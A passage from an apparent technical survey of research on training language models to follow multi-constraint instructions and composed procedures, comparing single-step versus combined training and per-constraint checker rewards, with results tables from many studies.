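Training on the exact pairs in the test, joined with "and", added less than 2 points. The model trained only on single tasks did nearly as well, and it did best on closing phrases with keywords. The comparison doesn't include a version without this training, so we can't tell how much any of it helped. All the new pairs include a closing phrase, which none of the models had been trained on, so they don't test whether a model can combine two constraints it has learned separately.

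Aksu and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on their full collection of single and combined tasks. It met keyword and length constraints together 68.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on an older collection of single tasks. Most of this improvement comes from better control of length, since the new model met length constraints alone 83.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the older one. Multiplying each model's success rate on keywords by its success rate on length gives expected rates of 73% and 46% for the combined task, close to the actual results.

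This is how atomic training is supposed to work, with improvement on the weaker constraint also improving results on the pair. The calculation is rough because the single and paired tests used different examples. The new collection also added whole datasets, so the better length control may not come from the combined tasks. And with only two constraints, there is little opportunity for the interference that appears in longer lists.

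### Taking instructions apart to build better data

Some researchers use single constraints to construct training examples but always train the model on the complete instruction. *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeMoRecon, a method in which GPT-4 splits an instruction into parts, changes one part and puts the instruction back together. For example, a request for a polite 20-word message asking a supervisor for leave might become a request for a casual one. The answer to the original is the good example and the answer to the variant is the bad one, so the model has to learn how a single word changes which answer is correct.

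The experiments covered six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training with variants of the original instructions raised every model's score on IFEval, while training on the originals alone lowered it for five of the six. Qwen1.5 14B, for example, scored 47.9% before training, 39.9% after training on the originals alone, and about 56% after training with variants.

The comparison gives the variants an advantage, because they supplied several times as many examples and allowed preference training as well as SFT. On Yang and colleagues' own test of similar instructions, Llama 2 7B scored 56.3% after SFT on all 1,603 originals. It scored about the same, 56.5% to 57.1%, after SFT on a larger set of 500 originals with roughly five variants each. Much of the gain on that test may therefore come from having more examples.

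*Fine-Grained Constraint Generation-Verification for Improved Instruction-Following* (Liang, Hou and Wang, 2025) instead uses single constraints to check the answers. In its method, FiGV, a language model adds constraints that suit each instruction, nearly five on average, and removes combinations that clash. It then writes several answers and scores each one constraint by constraint, using generated programs to help check constraints such as length. The highest-scoring answer goes into the training data.

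| GLM-4 9B after SFT, strict success (%) | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| Constraints added, answers not checked | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| Each answer checked as a whole | 63.6 | 57.5 |
| Each constraint checked separately | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| Each constraint checked separately, with programs | 67.1 | 58.5 |

Adding the constraints made by far the biggest difference, about 21 points on IFEval. Checking them one by one instead of all at once added 1.3 points, or 3.5 when programs helped with the checking. How answers were checked mattered more in preference training, where separate checks with programs gave 73.9% and whole-answer checks gave 66.0%. Building a preference pair requires knowing which of two answers is better, and a single yes or no for the whole answer can't distinguish one that breaks one constraint from one that breaks four.

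### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated He and colleagues' comparison by fine-tuning a current model on matched sets of single and combined constraints. *LIFT* (2026) compares training mixtures on Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it varies prompt format and whether the prompts are ordered from easy to hard.

Pyatkin and colleagues came closest to repeating He and colleagues' experiment, but they rewarded models for meeting constraints instead of having them imitate answers. They trained models on prompts with one to *n* constraints, varying *n* from 1 to 6. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, allowing up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. Qwen2.5 7B also did best on IFBench when it trained on more than one constraint per prompt.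 As in He and colleagues' experiment, prompts with more constraints gave the model more practice per example, so the benefit may not come from combining constraints.

*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) has a more direct test of whether a model can learn about constraints in isolation. The method rewards each token according to how much a constraint changes its probability. If *C* is the full set of constraints and ℓ is the token's log-probability, there are two ways to measure the effect of constraint *cᵢ*:

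$$\underbrace{\ell(C) - \ell(C \setminus \{c_i\})}_{\text{removed from the full set}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\ell(\{c_i\}) - \ell(\varnothing)}_{\text{added on its own}}$$

The two differ when constraints interact. For example, a short first sentence matters much more when a three-sentence requirement is combined with a 20-word limit. Training with the isolated measure produced scores 2.7 points lower on average and 14.1 points lower on the hardest tier of one benchmark. Isolation may therefore do little harm when a prompt has two constraints, as in CESAR, and much more when it has many.

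Recent training recipes tend to use combined constraints. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues had a language model expand a pool of handwritten single-constraint instructions into 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, training on single prompts with many requirements raised a model's score for remembering instructions across a conversation from 23.6% to 45.7%. The suggested explanation is that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one after another. The improvement comes from a single training run, and neither recipe includes a version trained on the same constraints one at a time.

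## Does training on single steps help models carry out whole procedures?

In *Laying the Foundation First?* (2024), Huang and colleagues used mathematical word problems to test whether improvement from practice on single steps carries over to whole procedures. They found that the improvement hardly carried over.

The problems, like the one about a runner's weekly sprints, require arithmetic and unit conversion. The original set mostly uses short numbers and the same few units, so Huang and colleagues also wrote a harder set with longer numbers and more varied units. One version of each model trained on a skill by itself, such as working out 12 × 43.5 as 12 × 40 plus 12 × 3 plus 12 × 0.5. A second version trained on word problems whose solutions include this kind of working. A third did both, starting with the skill by itself.

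| Accuracy on hard problems (%) | Arithmetic, LLaMA-2 7B | Arithmetic, Mistral 7B | Units, LLaMA-2 7B | Units, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems only | 13.60 | 20.41 | 6.03 | 21.55 |
| Skill by itself | 13.76 | 22.45 | 8.62 | 25.00 |
| Skill worked into word problems | 24.66 | 32.65 | 18.86 | 37.93 |
| Skill by itself, then worked into problems | 28.06 | 36.56 | 20.68 | 40.51 |

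The arithmetic percentages fit a test of 588 problems, so training on arithmetic alone helped LLaMA-2 solve only one more problem and Mistral 12 more. The models had learned a better way to multiply, but no training example showed them using it while solving a word problem. Training on examples that showed this raised LLaMA-2's score by 11 points.

Practising the skill first added another 2 to 4 points in all four columns. These versions also trained on more data, which may explain the gain better than the order of training does.

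### Longer inputs, new combinations and new tasks

A test of transfer can differ from the training data in several ways. Suppose a model has been trained to insert one item into lists of five to ten items and, in separate examples, to delete one. A list of 30 items or a run of 30 insertions would be a longer input. A prompt that mixes insertions with deletions would be a new combination. Sorting the list would be a new task, because the training examples did not include sorting.

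Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on the others. A model could learn to switch between insertions and deletions but lose its place after 15 of them, or handle very long lists but be unable to sort one. For the models that practised a skill by itself, the hard word problems mainly test new combinations, since these models had trained on both the skill and word problems but never on the two together.

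### Single operations or chains of them

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) gives the most direct comparison of training on single steps and training on whole procedures. He et al., a different team from the one behind *From Complex to Simple*, trained one copy of Qwen3 4B only on single operations and another only on chains of operations. The operations modify lists, search trees, heaps and other structures that programs use to store data. Each prompt explains the rules and lists the operations in order, so the model doesn't have to plan.

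Both copies trained for the same number of steps and earned a reward only when the final state was right. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. A chain's length is both the size of its starting structure and its number of operations, so the longest test problems were much harder than anything in training.

Training on single operations made the model better at them but barely helped with chains. Training on chains improved both, and a model trained only on chains did about as well on single operations as one trained only on single operations. The gap between the two kinds of training was wider when chains mixed insertions with deletions. On these mixed chains, single-operation training gave little or no benefit, and OLMo-3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

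Each chain has five to ten operations, so the chain examples also gave the model roughly seven times as much practice as the same number of single-step examples. But lack of practice can't explain the results on the hardest task, building a segment tree, which involves splitting a list in half repeatedly, summarising each piece and then merging the summaries. Every version of the model, including the untrained one, got nearly all the single steps right. Yet the accuracy of the model trained on single steps fell to almost zero on whole trees as the lists grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply.

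He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on how often a chain of *T* steps fails:

$$P(\text{chain fails}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and *c* is an operation together with its input. The function *q*(*c*) is the share of single-step training examples that contain *c*, and μₜ(*c*) is the probability that the model encounters *c* at step *t*, given that all earlier steps were correct.

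If situations occur in the same proportions in single-step training as in ten-step chains, *C* is 10. With an error rate of 1% per step, at most 10% of chains fail, close to the 9.6% from the compounding rule. If one situation is five times as common in the chains as in the training data, the limit rises to 50%. The formula gives no limit for a segment tree, because several steps may be ready at once, which never happens in a single-step example.

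Transfer from whole procedures to single steps is easier to guarantee than the reverse. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the result, a model that fails 10% of procedures can't get the first step wrong in more than 10% of them.

The formula gives a worst case, and actual transfer may be much better. Unfamiliar situations also probably don't fully explain the results for the simplest structure, because a list that has had three insertions looks much like any other short list. It may matter more that the single-operation examples never required the model to start another operation after finishing the first.

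A small experiment by He and colleagues with software tools supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3 4B on either 300 requests that needed one function call or 300 that needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. Training on single calls did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. The calls don't depend on each other's results, so an error in one can't cause errors in later ones. The model trained on single calls may have stopped after one, much as models trained on single tasks often answered only half of a two-part request.

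After chain training, the model coped with search trees that were more lopsided than those in training, but it improved only modestly on new tasks, such as trees that organise points in several dimensions or clinic appointments described in ordinary language. When He and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model did well on inputs of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones.

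### When there is nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning on chains can also fail completely, even in a model that does every step perfectly. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. The test problems combine two to four operations and always include both F and G.

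Qu gave small models different amounts of practice through supervised fine-tuning, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows the share of chains each model got right before and after reinforcement learning.

| Practice beforehand | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Gemma 3 1B (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately, then 100 chains | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
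| F and G separately, then 300 chains | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only, then 300 chains | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

After practising F and G separately, all three models did each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any of the 150 test chains in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of them still solved none. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely, so a model learns nothing from a prompt when every response fails.

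Qu looked back at Gemma's 2,000 training problems and found that the model had solved 6 of them at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model, although the test before training had shown no sign of this ability.

Practice on single operations still helped. With the same 300 example chains, Qwen3 got 75.1% of test chains right if it had practised both operations separately and 0.3% if it had practised only F. The version that practised both had more training, but most of the extra was practice on a single operation.

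Qu describes a similar earlier experiment with more encouraging results, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), in which models first learned individual functions and never saw certain combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new settings. The two experiments' results are compatible if the models in the earlier one sometimes got a combination right by themselves, as Gemma did.

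These results also bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. After 300 example chains, Qwen2.5 could solve 53.3% of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 97.1%. Gemma's figure was already 98.7% before reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities therefore depends on what the model could already do. The experiments used toy operations and models with under 2 billion parameters, so the exact amounts of practice won't apply elsewhere.

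### Separate skills first, then combinations

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills only in models that have already learned the separate skills. They wrote biographies of thousands of invented people, so that no model could know the facts from pretraining. The two skills are recalling facts learned in training and finding facts in the prompt. A combined question needs both. For example, it might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor. The prompt names only the editor, so the model has to recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

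The tests contain two kinds of new questions. Some link familiar relations in a new order, such as going from a person to their spouse and then to the spouse's job. Others include a relation, such as "advisor", that appeared in no training question.

| Accuracy on combined questions (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, new order | Qwen2.5 1.5B, new relation | Llama 3.2 1B, new order | Llama 3.2 1B, new relation |
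|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on separate skills | 26.9 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| SFT on combinations | 60.2 | 26.1 | 41.0 | 10.5 |
| SFT on combinations, then reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 33.1 | 71.5 | 17.1 |
| SFT on separate skills, then reinforcement learning | 66.7 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 36.9 |

In both rows with reinforcement learning, the models earned rewards on combined questions. Models that started from separate skills did clearly better on questions with a new relation, and three repeated runs with Qwen confirmed this. When only the order was new, starting from separate skills did not help. Qwen did equally well either way, and Llama did 13 points worse with that start.

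Models can also learn to combine skills without reinforcement learning. In a further comparison, SFT on a mixture of separate and combined questions reached 43.3% accuracy on new relations, not far below the 50.9% from training on separate skills followed by reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the separate skills did not work, leaving accuracy at about 28% on every kind of combined question.

After learning the separate skills, Qwen also needed fewer than 10% of the combined questions to match the average score of a model that had trained on all 181,000. Reinforcement learning moved the first mistake in Qwen's wrong answers from an average of 18.5% of the way through the chain of facts to 71.8%. The first mistake usually came when the model had to find something in the prompt before reinforcement learning, and when it had to recall something from training afterwards.

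But each of Cheng and colleagues' atomic skills involves more than one step. Their separate-skill questions already link two to five facts, all from memory or all from the prompt, so the models had practised working through a chain and only had to learn to switch between sources. The models also got about a quarter of the combined questions right before any reinforcement learning, so there were many correct answers to reward. Qu's models had practised one operation at a time and started with zero accuracy.

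### What the experiments agree on

All these experiments support combining steps in the training data, but they differ on whether separate training on each step is worth adding. He and colleagues got good results from chains alone, while Qu's models learned little from chains when they had not been trained on one of the operations separately.

The most likely reason is that the models started with different abilities. He and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, and Qwen3 4B did almost every step of a segment tree correctly before training. Qu's models had to learn G from scratch. Practicing a step separately seems to help most when a model can't yet do it, and least when the model already does it reliably but can't complete a chain of steps. The strongest models of late 2026 are more likely to have the second problem on ordinary business procedures, but none of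 these experiments includes such a model.

Practice on chains also may not always improve single steps. Qu tested models on G alone after they had seen it only inside chains. They scored 1% or less, although they sometimes used G correctly in a whole chain. This is weak evidence against He and colleagues' finding, because these models got fewer than 1% of chains right and so had barely learned G.

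### Practice at picking up where another step ended

If models fail because they stop after one skill, training could teach them to continue even if the data contains no real combinations of skills. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this by changing the worked solutions for single skills. In some examples, they put random letters before the solution and tag the letters as an earlier part of it. The model learns to write its own part after an earlier one.

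At test time, the model writes a trace for one skill, a program adds the tag for the next part, and the model continues. This method requires specifying in advance how many skills the problem needs.

Yin and colleagues tested pairs of simple skills: finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplying the numeric code of a letter. They combined the skills either by training one model on both or by training a separate model on each and merging the weights. The training data contained no problems that required both skills.

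| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on pairs (%) | One model, ordinary traces | One model, composable traces | Merged, ordinary traces | Merged, composable traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplying | 3.6 | 96.3 | 70.4 | 95.4 |
| Joining and next letter | 60.9 | 63.3 | 54.8 | 19.2 |
| Joining and multiplying | 72.1 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

The 93-point gain in the first row is the exception. The ordinary model had learned both skills but never used both in the same response to these problems, while the model trained on composable traces did so 98.9% of the time. For the other pairs, composable traces added about 2 points when one model learned both skills. In one case, merging made the result far worse. On problems with three skills, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.7%. On competition mathematics, where the skills are harder to separate, it rose from 44.6% to 46.5%.

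Composable traces also helped models learn from a few real combinations. Yin and colleagues gave the models up to 500 combined problems with answers but no worked solutions, then trained them on their own correct solutions. On joining letters and finding the next letter, Llama 2 7B rose from 6.5% to 69.6% with composable traces but stayed at 0% with ordinary ones. Although this method is not reinforcement learning, it failed with ordinary traces for the same reason as in Qu's experiment, because a model that never gets a combination right has no correct solutions to learn from.

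### Training on the execution of rules

Some researchers train models to write out every action of an algorithm. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. The model was first trained on four subtasks: multiplying single digits, adding the carry, picking out a digit, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. It was then trained on 1,800 complete multiplications. For 5847 × 2, it learned to take the 7, multiply it by 2 to get 14, write down 4, carry 1, and move on to the next digit.

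The full method, LLM-DAL, got 42.1% of new multiplications right, compared with 13.5% for a model trained only on complete multiplications. This fits the pattern of single skills followed by combinations. But the LLM-DAL model's responses often stopped too soon, so a program prompted it to continue up to ten times. Ben Slama and Armetta do not state whether the comparison model got the same help. If it did not, some of the gain may come from the repeated prompts.

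Just before the model trained on complete multiplications, its accuracy on the subtasks was between 99% and 99.8%. If it kept those rates throughout a five-digit problem and errors were independent, it would get about 91% of the answers right. It actually got less than half that percentage right, even though the test numbers had no more digits than those in training. Accurate single steps and practice at combining them were not enough to make this small model multiply reliably.

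A broader approach is to train on many complete procedures and hope the model learns to follow procedures in general. *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 88 tasks, most from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt contains the procedure, usually as a short Python program. The model has to quote each line before carrying it out, then state how the variables have changed. To add up the digits of 15, for instance, it writes out the line that takes the last digit, notes that the sum is now 5 and that 1 is left, and repeats the loop.

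The Meta-RFFT method has two stages. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first trained on 76 of the tasks, with inputs of up to 15 items. They then trained briefly on each of the other 12 tasks, with inputs of only 1 to 5 items, and were tested on inputs of up to 30. On these longer inputs, both models did better than versions that had trained only on the new task. The 7B model's accuracy fell slowly as the inputs grew, and the 32B model's barely fell.

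Many of the remaining errors came from loops. Models stopped too early or kept going until they ran out of space, as untrained models do on long procedures. The first stage made the number of repetitions much more accurate. An early version that fitted the new training examples less well still did better on long inputs, so the benefit did not come only from fitting those examples better.

The comparison gives Meta-RFFT one advantage. Its models had trained on inputs of up to 15 items in other tasks, while the other models had trained on at most five. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practice at writing long answers, which would still help models carry out procedures.

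A stricter test left out the second stage, so the models had no training on the new task, only a procedure and one worked example in the prompt. Models that had completed the first stage, this time with 100,000 additional examples of randomly assembled rules, clearly did better on the new LeetCode tasks than the original models. This is the best evidence here that following a supplied procedure can improve as a general skill. But these models practiced whole procedures of many kinds, so the result does not show that practicing single steps would have the same effect.

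### Procedures written as code

Hu and colleagues used Python because it is clear and unambiguous. Most business procedures are written in ordinary language, so the researchers also rewrote one of the new tasks, adding up digits, as numbered instructions in English. The model trained on 76 tasks in code still did better, at lengths from 12 to 30, than one trained only on the new task. One task is limited evidence, but the model had evidently learned more than the meaning of particular Python commands.

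*Programming by Backprop* compares the two forms when the procedure appears in the training data instead of the prompt. To test whether a model could carry out a procedure it had only read, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the text of some procedures with examples of their results, and on the text of other procedures without examples.

Training on single steps could help to some extent. For Qwen3 14B, reading a single piece of code was about as effective as training on 100 worked examples of what the code does. Models learned arithmetic procedures better from code than from equivalent descriptions in ordinary language. They also had a limited ability to combine two procedures they had learned separately.

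Even so, the models were less reliable than when the procedure was in the prompt. A developer who wants a model to follow a particular procedure should still include it in the prompt. Code may be a good format for the training examples.

Earlier work also tried to help models handle longer inputs by training them on more elaborate reasoning. Hu and colleagues cite *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) as an example, and note that this work mostly dealt with one simple task at a time, such as addition.

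### Right answers and supplied steps

A model can reach the right answer without following the steps it learned or was given. Most of these experiments scored only the result, so they would not detect this.

| Experiment | What was new in the test | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and units in word problems | New combinations | Final answer |
| Operations on lists and trees | Longer inputs, new combinations, some new tasks | Final state |
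| F and G on strings of digits | New combinations | Every intermediate state and the final answer |
| Facts from memory and from the prompt | New combinations, including unseen relations | Final answer |
| Composable traces | New combinations | Final answer on the letter and number tasks |
| LLM-DAL | New numbers of the same length | Correct multiplication |
| Meta-RFFT | New tasks and longer inputs | Final answer, with a separate count of loops |
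| Procedures learned from text | Procedures without worked examples | Correct output |

Yin and colleagues' results show that a model's accuracy can differ widely from how often it writes out the working it has learned. On problems that involved joining letters and multiplying, the model with ordinary traces gave the right answer 72.1% of the time, but only 32.1% of its responses contained the working for both skills. With composable traces, that share rose to 81.3% while accuracy rose by only 2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

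He and colleagues scored only the final state because asking the model to report intermediate states lowered its accuracy in early trials. Requiring JSON output also lowered accuracy. Their checker was deliberately tolerant about format and accepted an answer surrounded by extra text. Some models that carried out chains correctly might therefore still fail a strict instruction to report each step or to reply with only the final list.

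Qu's checker is the strictest because it accepts a chain only if every intermediate string is right. But each operation changes the string, so a model that skips one will usually get the wrong answer anyway. Rewarding the right answer gives a model no incentive to carry out steps that don't affect the result, such as logging a completed check, and none of these experiments tested whether models skip such steps.

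## Does rewarding each checked constraint work better than imitation?

Atomic constraints can also be used for scoring. The model trains on whole instructions with reinforcement learning, and a checker tests each constraint separately to determine the reward. Unlike imitation, this method doesn't need good example answers, only a way to check the model's own.

### One training step

For the earlier request about autumn leaves, the model writes several responses, and four short programs check each response against the four constraints. The four results for each response must then be combined into a single reward. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. An average reward is the share of constraints the response meets.

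Most of these studies use GRPO, which scores each response's reward *r*ᵢ relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes every token in the response more likely if this "advantage" is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The two rewards give the same training signal for the five earlier responses about leaves. Two responses met all four constraints and three met three. The all-or-nothing reward scores these groups 1 and 0, and the fractional reward scores them 1 and 0.75, but rescaling turns both pairs into advantages of +1.22 and −0.82.

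The rewards differ when the model is weaker. None of these four imagined responses meets every constraint:

| Response | Three sentences | At most 60 words | "Chlorophyll" | No commas | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from this prompt. That would happen often with long lists of constraints. If a model meets each of ten constraints 70% of the time, independently, about 84% of groups of six responses will contain no response that meets all ten.

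Training on the average reward makes the model write more like F and less like I, which helps with the sentence count and the keyword. It doesn't help the model learn to avoid commas, because H, the only response without them, has an advantage of zero, while F, which contains commas, is reinforced most.

Some researchers combine partial credit with a bonus for meeting every constraint. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for meeting all of them, −2 for meeting none, and the share met for anything in between. If a prompt has four constraints, meeting all four instead of three therefore adds 1.25 points, rather than the 0.25 that the share alone would add.

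### Writing the checkers automatically

Handwritten checkers limit how many kinds of constraint a model can train on. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) had language models write the checkers instead. Their method, AutoIF, starts from handwritten instructions with one constraint each, and a model writes more in the same style. For each constraint, the model writes several checking functions and test cases. AutoIF keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half the functions get it right.

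The model also translates each function back into an instruction, and AutoIF drops the constraint if the new instruction contradicts the original. AutoIF then attaches the remaining constraints to real user requests and removes pairs that make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit.

Dong and colleagues used the checks to select answers for SFT and to build preference pairs for DPO. After training, Llama 3 70B met 90.4% of IFEval's individual constraints under the loose checker. IFEval is a favourable test for this method because its constraints, like those used in training, can be checked by a short program.

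Agreement among functions can't catch a misreading they all share. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.3% accuracy for its generated checkers, after a model rewrote them when a hand-checked sample fell short. If errors are independent, about one in seven prompts with four such checkers will have at least one wrong checker.

### Imitation and reward on the same data

*Replay Failures as Successes* provides the most direct comparison. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models on the same 16,000 prompts, each with more than five constraints. SFT trained the models to imitate GPT-5's answers, and DPO trained them to prefer those answers to Qwen2.5 7B's. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own responses and received one of the two rewards. Programs checked the hard constraints, and DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft ones.

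| Strict success (%) | Before | SFT | DPO | All-or-nothing reward | Average reward | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.9 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
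| Qwen3 4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 31.3 | 27.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

Across three models and seven benchmarks, the average reward beat SFT in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 4.3 points on average. SFT made the model worse than it was before training in eight of these comparisons, while the average reward never did. The average reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by only 0.7 points. Using the same judge in training and testing may have favoured reinforcement learning on some benchmarks, but not on IFEval or IFBench, where programs check the responses.

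Hong and colleagues found a wider gap. They trained on about 31,000 Chinese and English instructions, averaging 7.8 constraints each. They argue that hard constraints, such as valid JSON, need to be checked by a program, while soft ones, such as an encouraging tone, need to be judged by comparing answers.

STAIF therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model learns to prefer a good answer to three bad ones. The bad answers respond to altered versions of the instruction, one with half its soft constraints removed, one with all of them removed, and one with them reversed. In the second stage, the model's reward is the average over the hard constraints alone.

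| Qwen2.5 7B, strict success (%) | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 29.2 |
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Checker reward on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then checker reward, on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

The checker reward alone beat SFT by 12 points on IFBench. Separating soft from hard constraints improved the score by about 3 points over applying both methods to every constraint, a modest gain for single training runs. STAIF helped less on CFBench, which has more varied constraints, raising strict success from 44% to 51%.

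### Learning from failures

The "Replay" column in the first comparison shows the method that Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose. It takes a failed response, rewrites the instruction without the constraints that the response broke, and trains on the new pair as a success. Response H, for example, becomes a correct answer to a request for at most 60 words without commas. The original pair stays in the training data with a reward of zero, so the model trains on the same text as a success under one instruction and a failure under another.

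For each prompt, the model writes six responses and the method replays two failures. Early in training, the method favours failures with more varied wording, and later those that met more constraints. This selection helps only a little, since replaying random failures still beat the average reward in 20 of 21 comparisons. Replay also reintroduces some atomic training, because a response that met only one constraint is replayed with an instruction shortened to one constraint.

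Failed responses can't help a model learn a constraint that it never meets, because they contain no success to reinforce. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved Qwen3 1.7B most consistently on constraints that were already easy for it. The model barely improved on some that it rarely met at first. A response earns the same reward for meeting an easy constraint as for meeting a hard one.

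Their first remedy is a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning, using up to 100 of the model's own successful responses for each hard type of constraint, about 900 in all. If the model had no successes for a type, they added a line to the prompt telling it to focus on that constraint first.

The second remedy gives larger rewards for rarer successes. The reward for meeting a constraint is 1 minus the share of the group that met it, plus a bonus for meeting pairs of constraints that are rarely met together. In the group above, meeting the 60-word limit would earn 0, because every response met it, while obeying the comma ban would earn 0.75. Without the pair bonus, H's advantage would rise from 0 to +0.28 and G's would fall to −0.28, so the model would now learn something about the comma ban.

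| Strict success (%) | Qwen3 1.7B, IFEval | Qwen3 1.7B, IFBench | Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.6 | 18.5 | 71.9 | 27.7 |
| Equal reward for each constraint | 84.1 | 35.1 | 90.0 | 39.5 |
| SFT on hard constraints first | 88.3 | 39.2 | 91.2 | 43.1 |
| SFT first, then rarity-weighted reward | 89.0 | 44.3 | 92.9 | 48.4 |

The best recipe thus includes a little imitation, since 100 examples per type generally worked better than 500. Every version of the model failed to learn some constraints, such as copying the characters between positions 13 and 43 of a text.

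### Constraints outside the training data

The IFBench gains in these experiments are evidence that checker rewards can help with unfamiliar constraints. Zhang, Yin and colleagues trained on data released by Pyatkin and colleagues, which has 29 new types of constraint with checkers. None of these types appear in IFBench. Even with an equal reward for each constraint, Qwen3 1.7B's IFBench score nearly doubled to 35%, but this was still far below its 84% on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. Pyatkin and colleagues also conclude that generalization is difficult.

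Transfer may depend on how varied the training constraints are. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on about 22,000 instructions with five broad types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. The model improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some outside those five. However, Hong and colleagues found that training raised its score from 68% to 85% on IFEval but only from 22.1% to 23.5% on IFBench. The training sets differ in other ways too, so variety may not be the only reason.

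*VerIF* also tested what each kind of checker contributes. Removing the language-model judge lowered the CFBench score from 72 to 59, so a model trained only on constraints that programs can check may do worse on other constraints.

Rubrics extend the method to requirements that no program can check. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-5-mini checked each response against them one at a time. The reward is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets 28 of 30 gets a much higher reward than one that meets 15.

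Each criterion covers the smallest meaningful unit, because splitting further can reward answers that are wrong but look similar to the right one. The experts tested every criterion by editing a response so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The fix was to define alliteration more precisely.

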